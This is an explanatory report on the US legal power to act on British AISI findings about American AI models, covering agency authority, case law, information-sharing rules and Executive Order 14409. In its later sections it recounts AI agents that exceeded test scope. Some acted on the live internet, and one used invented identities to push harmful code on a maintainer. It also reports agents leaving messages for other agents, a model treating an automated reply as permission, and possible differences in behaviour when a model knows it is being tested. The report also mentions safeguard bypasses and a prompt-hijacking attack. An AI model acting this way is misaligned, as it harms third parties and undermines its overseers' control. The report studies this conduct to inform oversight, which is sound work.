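# Whether the United States government has legal power to act on foreign AI test findings

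## What happens when another country's testers find danger in an American AI model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models, including those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, whether its safeguards work, and whether it does things its developer did not intend. A finding is a tester's conclusion on one of these questions, together with the evidence for it. AISI shares findings with allied governments. For an American model, the relevant ally is the United States, because the company is subject to American law.

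If AISI tells the US government that an American model is dangerous, a US agency might receive the warning, demand more information from the company, restrict the model, or do nothing. Each of these options raises its own legal question. Neither AISI nor the US center that does the same kind of testing can give orders to an American developer, so any order would have to come from another agency with statutory authority to issue it.

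### The two testing bodies

AISI dates from November 2023. The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. (Its place in government has become less clear: when a House of Commons committee wrote *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the AI minister in September, it addressed him at the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.)

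The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets models because companies agree to hand them over. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, said in April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models "in close collaboration" with their developers, and that its findings led to changes before deployment. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his answer. Narayan was describing his own department's institute, but his account is believable because companies have their own reasons to fix flaws before customers find them.

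Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in an opinion piece, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, Business Standard carried a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with AISI and had given no explanation (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

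AISI also cannot stop a release. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their public launch. The peer said these included weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister agreed AISI had tested both models before launch, did not confirm the rest, and responded to the request for new powers by pointing to the existing regulators of each sector. The claim that Anthropic ignored a warning therefore rests on one peer's statement, though nothing in British law would have prevented the company from doing so.

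The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when testers find harm. In July it complained that AISI's technical work was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). By August Narayan was defending the voluntary system without ruling out a law, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

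The American center has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.

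CAISI also gets its models by agreement. Its predecessor announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk recounts in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it isn't refusing. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from across government, gives regular feedback. A finding can therefore reach departments that have powers over companies,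 but sharing it doesn't give CAISI those powers.

The center's tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include "voluntary agreements" with developers and help for industry with "voluntary standards". None involves ordering a company to do anything. CAISSI is also to represent US interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task makes the center an awkward recipient for a British tester's warning, though it is the natural one. A finding isn't a regulation, and one office can do both jobs.

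In July 2026 the center still had no statute of its own. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was sponsoring H.R. 9363, a bill to write it into law with $20 million a year. He told a hearing that the center probably needed closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its actual funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still gave the figure as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

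On the same date the center had no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the center's acting director. The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, said the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story worried that political staff might mute findings the industry disliked, while others thought closeness to the President might bring the center money and attention.

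The same story said that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular models had stopped. The claim about research is not quite right, because on 24 November CAISSI released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help a person gets from a model. But the draft is guidance on method, not a public report on what a named American model can do.

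### Where a federal agency gets its power

American agencies have no general power to deal with danger. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. Even an official who is fully convinced by an alarming test finding must therefore find a statutory provision that covers the company, the product and the kind of order in question.

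The President cannot fill every gap in the law with an executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch. The leading case on this limit is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not rely on a statute to authorise the seizure; his lawyers argued that the Constitution gave him the power directly. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a President's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised this one.

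Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than Black's. He thought a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against what Congress wants. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered a seizure power in 1947 and decided against it.

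A President can do quite a lot within the government in response to foreign test findings. An executive order could direct CAISI to set up a secure channel with AISI, named officials to answer every British finding within ten days, or the Commerce Department to check whether its existing export powers apply. Without a statute or constitutional power behind it, the order could not require a private company to keep a model off the market. The same limit applies to Executive Order 14409, under which the National Security Agency uses classified tests to set a threshold for models with strong cyber capabilities.

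The US government does not need a statute to make a request of a developer. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and British access returned only after 17 days. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order. But it can legally refuse, which matters most when the company and the government disagree about how dangerous a model is.

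### Four things that "power to act" can mean

Receiving a finding requires the least legal authority. An agency needs hardly any to read a document that an ally sends it or to call the sender with questions, though rules on classified information and trade secrets may limit what it does with the document afterwards.

A power to compel information or tests goes much further. It lets the agency require a company to hand over its own test results, answer questions under oath or let government staff examine the model, with a penalty if the company refuses. An official who has only a British summary of a British test will usually want this power next, because the company knows far more about its model than any outside tester.

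A power to restrict a model covers orders to withdraw it, repair it, limit who can use it, or not release it. Some regulators can act only after a product is on sale and has proved dangerous. Others have pre-release authority, which means the law forbids a product's release until the government approves it, as with new prescription drugs.

A duty to respond binds the government but gives it no power over the company. Where a statute imposes this duty, an agency that receives a finding must act on it by a deadline, even if only by writing back with reasons. Without such a duty, an agency can usually ignore the finding legally.

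An agency can have strong power to compel information but no power to order action based on it, as in air safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can subpoena witnesses and records. It can't ground an aircraft or order a change to its design, because that power belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency within the Department of Transportation. The Board can only make recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation is free to refuse them, but Congress requires the Secretary to answer each one formally in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

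CAISI is in a much weaker position than the Board. It can receive a finding and repeat the test if the developer cooperates, but it has no subpoena power and no statute of its own that requires other departments to respond to it. AISI is in a weaker position still, because it is an office of a foreign government and has only the access the developer chooses to give it.

### Three example findings

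How the law applies depends on where the model is and what the testers found, so this section applies it to three invented cases. In each, AISI has told both the American developer and CAISI about the finding, and the developer either disputes it or won't act on it quickly. If the developer fixed the problem promptly, the government wouldn't need to force it to act.

The deployed-model finding concerns a model already on sale through an API, so customers use it over the internet while its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. AISI's testers have found a way to bypass the safeguards and get serious help with cyberattacks, such as working code for breaking into a company's network. Thousands of customers use the same model for ordinary work. The company could change the safeguards or cut off access within hours, either by choice or because someone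 with the authority ordered it to.

In the hypothetical unreleased-model finding, AISI has had early access to test a model that is still inside the company. While doing a routine task, the model takes damaging actions that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a machine outside the exercise and deleting files there. Real models have behaved in milder but similar ways: in 122 test runs over four days in July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified no real-world harm, according to eWeek. The hypothetical model has no customers, and the public may not know that it exists. A law that applies only when a company sells or advertises a product may not cover it, even though the company's own engineers could be using it every day.

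In the open-weights case, a company has announced that it will publish a model's weights next week for anyone to download, and AISI has concluded that the model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Once other people have copies, an order to the company won't get them back. To prevent this, an agency would need a power it could use before the publication date, based on a foreign test it may not have had time to repeat.

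## What legal weight a British or allied finding carries in Washington

No US statute requires an agency to act when a foreign government's testers find an AI model dangerous, and none forbids it from using the finding as evidence. By contrast, Congress has given foreign governments' decisions some legal effect in laws on cars and medicines.

Under the TREAD Act of 2000, a carmaker must tell the US Department of Transportation within five working days if a foreign government orders it to recall a vehicle that is identical or substantially similar to one it sells in the United States. A 2012 law lets the Food and Drug Administration rely on a foreign regulator's inspection of a drug factory instead of sending its own inspectors. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. When AISI reports the deployed-model finding, no American official has to respond by a deadline, and no federal statute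 requires the developer to pass the finding on.

Outside formal, trial-like hearings, though, agencies can consider almost any relevant material, including press reports, academic papers and complaints from rival companies. A private tip lay behind the June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models, and a test report from an allied government, whether Britain, Australia or Japan, is at least as respectable a starting point. In practice, it matters more whether the finding reaches an office with power over the company, in a form that office can use.

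### How a finding reaches a US agency

AISI can take a finding straight to the developer, which may fix the problem without anyone using a legal power. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such exchanges under the company's voluntary agreements with both governments' testers. In one case, CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the model to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI presented the work as a success because outsiders had found weaknesses it could then repair.

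Sharing a finding takes time even when both sides cooperate. AISI noticed on 28 July 2026 that agents in one of its tests were misbehaving, and it told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI published its own account the next day and promised clearer procedures for reporting such incidents. The six-day delay probably did little harm, because AISI had already stopped the test. In the open-weights case, with publication a week away, a similar delay would use up nearly all the time available.

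The developer's agreement with AISI may also limit what AISI can tell anyone else. A full finding can reveal the prompts that defeat a safeguard, the company's own test results, or the fact that an unreleased model exists. If the agreement requires the developer's consent to share this information, a developer that disputes the finding can delay it by withholding consent. AISI could break the agreement to warn of a grave danger, but it would risk losing access to the next model. Testers and companies seldom publish these terms in full, so outsiders can't easily tell how much AISI is allowed to share.

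The natural next recipient of a British finding is CAISI. The predecessors of AISI and CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. According to AISI's summary, they agreed to test models jointly and to share research insights, access to models and expert staff. Later that year they used the agreement to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. The cooperation continued after the change of US administration, and in July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

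The memorandum makes it easy for AISI and CAISI to contact each other, but it doesn't bind developers. Congress didn't enact it and the Senate didn't approve it as a treaty, so it can't give CAISI new powers. It also doesn't release AISI from any promise of confidentiality. It works best when a developer has given both institutes the same model and lets them share their findings. CAISI can then repeat the British test on its own copy, which is more useful to a US agency than a British summary.

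CAISSI can pass the finding to the security agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. A warning about cyberattacks could also bypass CAISSI and reach the National Security Agency (NSA) within hours. AISI designs its hardest cyber tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which exchanges intelligence with the NSA, its American counterpart, under an agreement that dates from 1946.

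Secrecy rules can stop American officials from sharing or using a British finding. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, covers information that a foreign government supplies in confidence. It presumes that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and American officials must protect the information at least as strictly as the sender did. The sender can also add originator control, a marking that bars the recipient from passing on or quoting the material without the sender's consent. The National Security Agency might then know about the danger while the export-control officials at the Commerce Department do not. Or those officials might read the British report but be unable to quote it in a letter to the company. AISI can solve this by writing an unclassified version, if someone asks for one early enough.

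The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information learned on the job, unless a law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act doesn't apply to AISI's staff in London, but it does apply to a CAISI engineer who wants to send AISI a developer's own test data so that the two teams can work out why their results differ. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court decided that a company can't sue under the Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's information. A developer that dislikes a finding could therefore slow the exchange of data by suing, and a cautious government lawyer may slow it even without a lawsuit.

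British officials worry that an American journalist or a rival company will ask for the finding under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Properly classified material is exempt. So is confidential commercial information, which since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) includes information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government on an assurance of privacy.

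AISI's own opinion about how dangerous a model is may fall outside both categories. Another exemption protects candid discussion within and between agencies, but in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017) a federal appeals court refused to extend it to requests that American officials had sent to foreign governments. CAISI therefore can't promise that every line of an unclassified British report will stay private. AISI could protect the report better by classifying it, but that would make it harder for the export-control office to use.

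### The SAFE WEB Act

One statute, the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, deals with this problem, though Congress wrote it for spam and cross-border fraud. It covers material that a foreign law enforcement agency "or other foreign government agency" gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, on condition that the FTC keep it confidential. The FTC need not release such material under the Freedom of Information Act or any other law. But it can't use the Act to withhold the material from Congress, and it must still obey a federal court's order in a case that the FTC or the United States has brought. If the FTC sued a developer over a British finding, the developer might well get to see the finding.

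AISI probably qualifies as a sender, even though it isn't a law enforcement agency, because it is part of a government department and the words "other foreign government agency" don't require investigative power. If a research organisation inside a department didn't count as an agency, the department could send the finding itself.

AISI probably doesn't qualify for help in return. The Act also lets the FTC use its investigative powers for a foreign body and share what it collects, but only if that body has law enforcement or investigative authority. AISI tests what companies choose to give it and has no such authority. The foreign investigation must also concern fraud, deception or practices similar to those the FTC polices. A British consumer regulator could meet both conditions and make the request instead if it had its own case about the model.

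The protection covers the FTC but not CAISI, the National Security Agency or the Commerce Department's export-control office. It doesn't oblige the FTC to open a case. Congress last extended the Act in 2020, to 30 September 2027.

### What a US agency has to add

Even an agency with power over the company can't order a model off the market simply because AISI has found it dangerous. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington distinguished between using an outsider's work and handing the outsider a decision.

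The case concerned local telephone networks. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks the established companies must lease to competitors, based on whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. The FCC left some of these decisions to state regulators, who knew their local markets better. The court held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but may delegate them to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", only if Congress has authorised it. The court reasoned that when an outsider decides, it can be unclear who is responsible, and the outsider may not share the agency's aims.

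The same judgment allows an agency to ask outsiders for facts and advice, as long as it makes the final decision itself and doesn't rubber-stamp theirs. The court also accepted that an agency may sometimes make its own permit conditional on an outside body's approval, though this helps only agencies that issue permits. An official can read AISI's report, check it and reach the same conclusion without delegating the decision. A federal rule that any model failing AISI's tests must leave the American market would delegate that decision to AISI.

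The agency has to show this checking in its written reasons. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its decision. Courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers add later. For the deployed-model finding, the agency would have to show that its statute covers a model sold through an API and explain why a narrower fix wouldn't be enough. It would also have to show that AISI's bypass works on the version customers use now, since the company can change its safeguards within hours.

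The law is less settled on how much of AISI's raw evidence the agency must hold. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), the same appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on published health studies without obtaining the underlying data. That is encouraging for an official who has AISI's report but not its transcripts. However, in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the court objected to rules based on data known, to a critical degree, only to the agency. A confidential British report that the company has never seen is closer to the data in *Portland Cement* than to a published study. Confidentiality can persuade AISI to share a finding, but it can also make an order based on that finding harder to defend.

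The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 is an example of how an American regulator treats foreign findings under pressure. After the type's second fatal crash in five months, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and British and European regulators followed the next day. None of these decisions bound the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said on 12 March that no other authority had given it data that would justify action. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data on the flight path. The FAA had clear legal power and knew the aircraft well, yet it still wanted data rather than other regulators' conclusions. An American official with a British AI finding would have less clear power and know the system less well, so it is important that AISI send its evidence along with its conclusions.

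### Why an agency may usually do nothing

The agency may also believe the finding and still take no action against the model. The leading case on such refusals is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, because it had never approved them as safe and effective for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. It reasoned that the choice depends on the agency's budget, its chances of winning and its other priorities, and that an agency that declines to act isn't using its coercive power against anyone.

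A challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute gives the agency clear instructions about when to enforce. The Court also left room for challenges when an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when it has adopted a policy so extreme that it has abandoned its statutory duties. None of these exceptions fits a refusal to act on a single British finding very well. An agency that says it is still studying the report, or has more urgent work, is hard to challenge.

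Someone who wants a general rule has slightly better prospects. Any interested person can petition an agency to issue one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and found its reasons inadequate. But the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate once it judged a pollutant dangerous. No federal statute imposes a comparable duty on an agency for AI models, so a court would have little to enforce.

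This discretion lets the government treat similar findings differently. A possible example comes from Forkast, a trade news site, which reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though AISI's results suggested that ways around its safeguards might be more serious than those in Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the government took offline in June 2026. One trade outlet's reading isn't strong evidence that the two cases were alike. Even if they were, *Chaney* would make it difficult for Anthropic, or anyone else, to get a court to order action against OpenAI.

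### AISI's findings on American models in 2026

The incident that AISI disclosed in August is the closest real counterpart to the unreleased-model finding, although it happened on AISI's own computers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to break in and retrieve a piece of data. The comparison included 122 runs across seven models, with 43 runs using Mythos 5 and 35 using GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks.

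In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

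AISI disclosed problems with its own test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The agents had no instructions on how they could use the internet, and no live monitoring was in place to stop them. AISI also couldn't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. An American agency could learn a lot from this report but would struggle to base an order on it, because the models were running in a configuration that no customer could buy, and a developer's lawyer would argue that AISI had helped to cause the behaviour.

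AISI notified GitHub, the code-hosting platform where much of the activity took place, and other affected parties. It was also working with both developers and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Neither AISI's account nor OpenAI's mentions any US agency receiving the warning or acting on it, though CAISI may still have made private enquiries.

AISI then tried to reproduce the behaviour safely, in a simulation with no connection to live systems. On 28 September it published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on the simulated supply chain (software that other people's systems depend on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The targets were outside the scope of the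 exercise. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may behave differently when it notices signs that it is in a simulation. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers, and Help Net Security reported AISI's view that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

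An official weighing that result would also have to consider contrary evidence in OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI wrote there on 3 September that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because a model might overstep less often in everyday programming but more often in a hard hacking exercise that resembles a past incident. But an agency that acted on AISI's figure without discussing OpenAI's would be ignoring relevant data, which is a mistake under *State Farm*.

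AISI tested Astra before its release but published its results more than three weeks after OpenAI issued the system card. Help Net Security reported no US government response to the finding. If AISI gave its results to CAISI before the launch, neither body has publicized it.

AISI's latest finding, in December 2026, concerned capability rather than disobedience. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because of a set-up error, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. AISI had spent five months on the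 range and expected no model released in 2026 to break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur put the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

In this case, Britain's NCSC responded publicly with advice for possible victims. It told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours and practise recovering from an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. An American cyber agency could issue similar advice immediately, without any power over OpenAI. That may be the most useful quick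 response to a finding about what attackers may soon be able to do.

AISI shared the December result with the British prime minister before publishing it, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter safeguards. The public warning therefore came after the release, even though AISI had started testing before it.

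### Washington asks to see the models first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint. A senior official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, Business Standard reported.

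A sensible argument for the request is that a model that finds weaknesses in networks will find them in American networks too, and each extra copy or account needs protection. AISI's July incident, in which its monitoring was too slow, also gave American officials a fair reason to ask how it handles powerful models. But a second government's testers bring different methods and can catch what the first team missed. If the US review runs late or never looks at the relevant risk, the delay removes a check when problems are easiest to fix.

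It is not entirely clear how much testing AISI lost. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That is consistent with Anthropic following the government's wishes, but the company declined to comment on the government's request.

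AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. If the policy of holding models back covered every frontier model, either the American review of Astra had finished by then or officials applied the policy loosely.

The White House restored British access to new AI models for safety tests in October after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. The Indian Express reported that, when asked about access to frontier systems, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's early access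 to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the arrangement was still working later in the autumn.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted on 13 October that the US administration hadn't published its framework for reviewing AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework isn't public, a developer can't easily tell AISI what it is allowed to share, or when.

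A US agency therefore can't count on a British warning arriving first. If American testers have already examined the model, AISI's finding becomes a second opinion. If the two results match, this can strengthen the agency's legal position, because it has a much better record to show a court. It is more awkward if the Americans have cleared the model and AISI then finds a serious danger. To act, officials would have to explain why they had changed their minds, and under *Chaney* they could easily do nothing instead. AISI has also learned that the White House can interrupt its access with a request, so it has a reason to be careful about how it delivers an embarrassing finding.

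## No federal permission is needed to release a model

An American company can sell a new general-purpose AI model, or publish its weights for anyone to download, without asking a federal agency first, because as of December 2026 no federal statute gives any agency authority over such models before release. Software sold to diagnose disease may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, but only because the law treats it as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, left them to consider whether to require testing of some models before release. Several bills would require such testing.

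Federal drug law is an example of pre-release authority. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, nobody may ship a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application for it. The manufacturer must run the trials and prove that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is insufficient, the FDA must refuse the application. Selling the drug anyway is a crime, even if the seller didn't know that approval was missing, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the stock.

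Under the original 1938 act, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so a drug could go on sale just because the agency was slow. Congress reversed this in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Since then, companies have needed the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

For aircraft, the law controls flying rather than selling. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety standards, and each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before anyone may fly it. The FAA lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking, so an approval system doesn't require the government to run every test itself.

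An AI developer does not have to apply for approval or prove anything before releasing a model. Officials have to make the case against a release, possibly within days. In the open-weights case, the company could agree with all of AISI's report and still publish the model next week, unless some other law prevented it. If the model were a drug, an unanswered report like that would probably be enough for the FDA to withhold approval.

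### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. The order asks developers for about a month of access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

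Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model" and decides which models exceed it. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, the center most likely to receive a British finding, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in the process.

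The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get early access. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

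Subsection (c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't treat section 3 as a source of power over releases, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the export order relied on a different source of authority, so it didn't breach subsection (c).

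The executive order requires the officials it names to carry out the President's instructions. It doesn't bind developers, and it sets no penalty for not taking part. Developers also can't enforce the order against the government, because section 5 says it creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the company would need to sue under some other law.

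The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so the open-weights finding, which concerns biological weapons, couldn't make the model a covered one. A model that is good at biology may also be good at hacking, and the NSA could designate it for that, but the benchmark still wouldn't measure the danger AISI had found. CAISI could investigate the biological danger only under a voluntary agreement.

The other two findings fit the order only partly. The deployed-model finding concerns cyberattacks, but section 3 deals with models before release and has no procedure for withdrawing a released model. The unreleased model does damage nobody asked for, which a test of hacking skill may not reveal. The company might also be using that model internally with no plan to release it, so the 30-day period might never begin.

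The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, because the criteria are classified and didn't go through public comment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, because these centres don't depend on developers for money. This would take time and staff, but it seems a sensible check on tests that outsiders can't see.

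### OpenAI's staged release in June

Officials were still designing the framework when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

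It is unclear how much control the government had over who got access. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only sent officials a list. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. If so, officials were deciding who could use a commercial product without identifying a law that let them.

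The restriction lasted about 12 days. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI could legally have refused the limited preview, but it agreed while objecting that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

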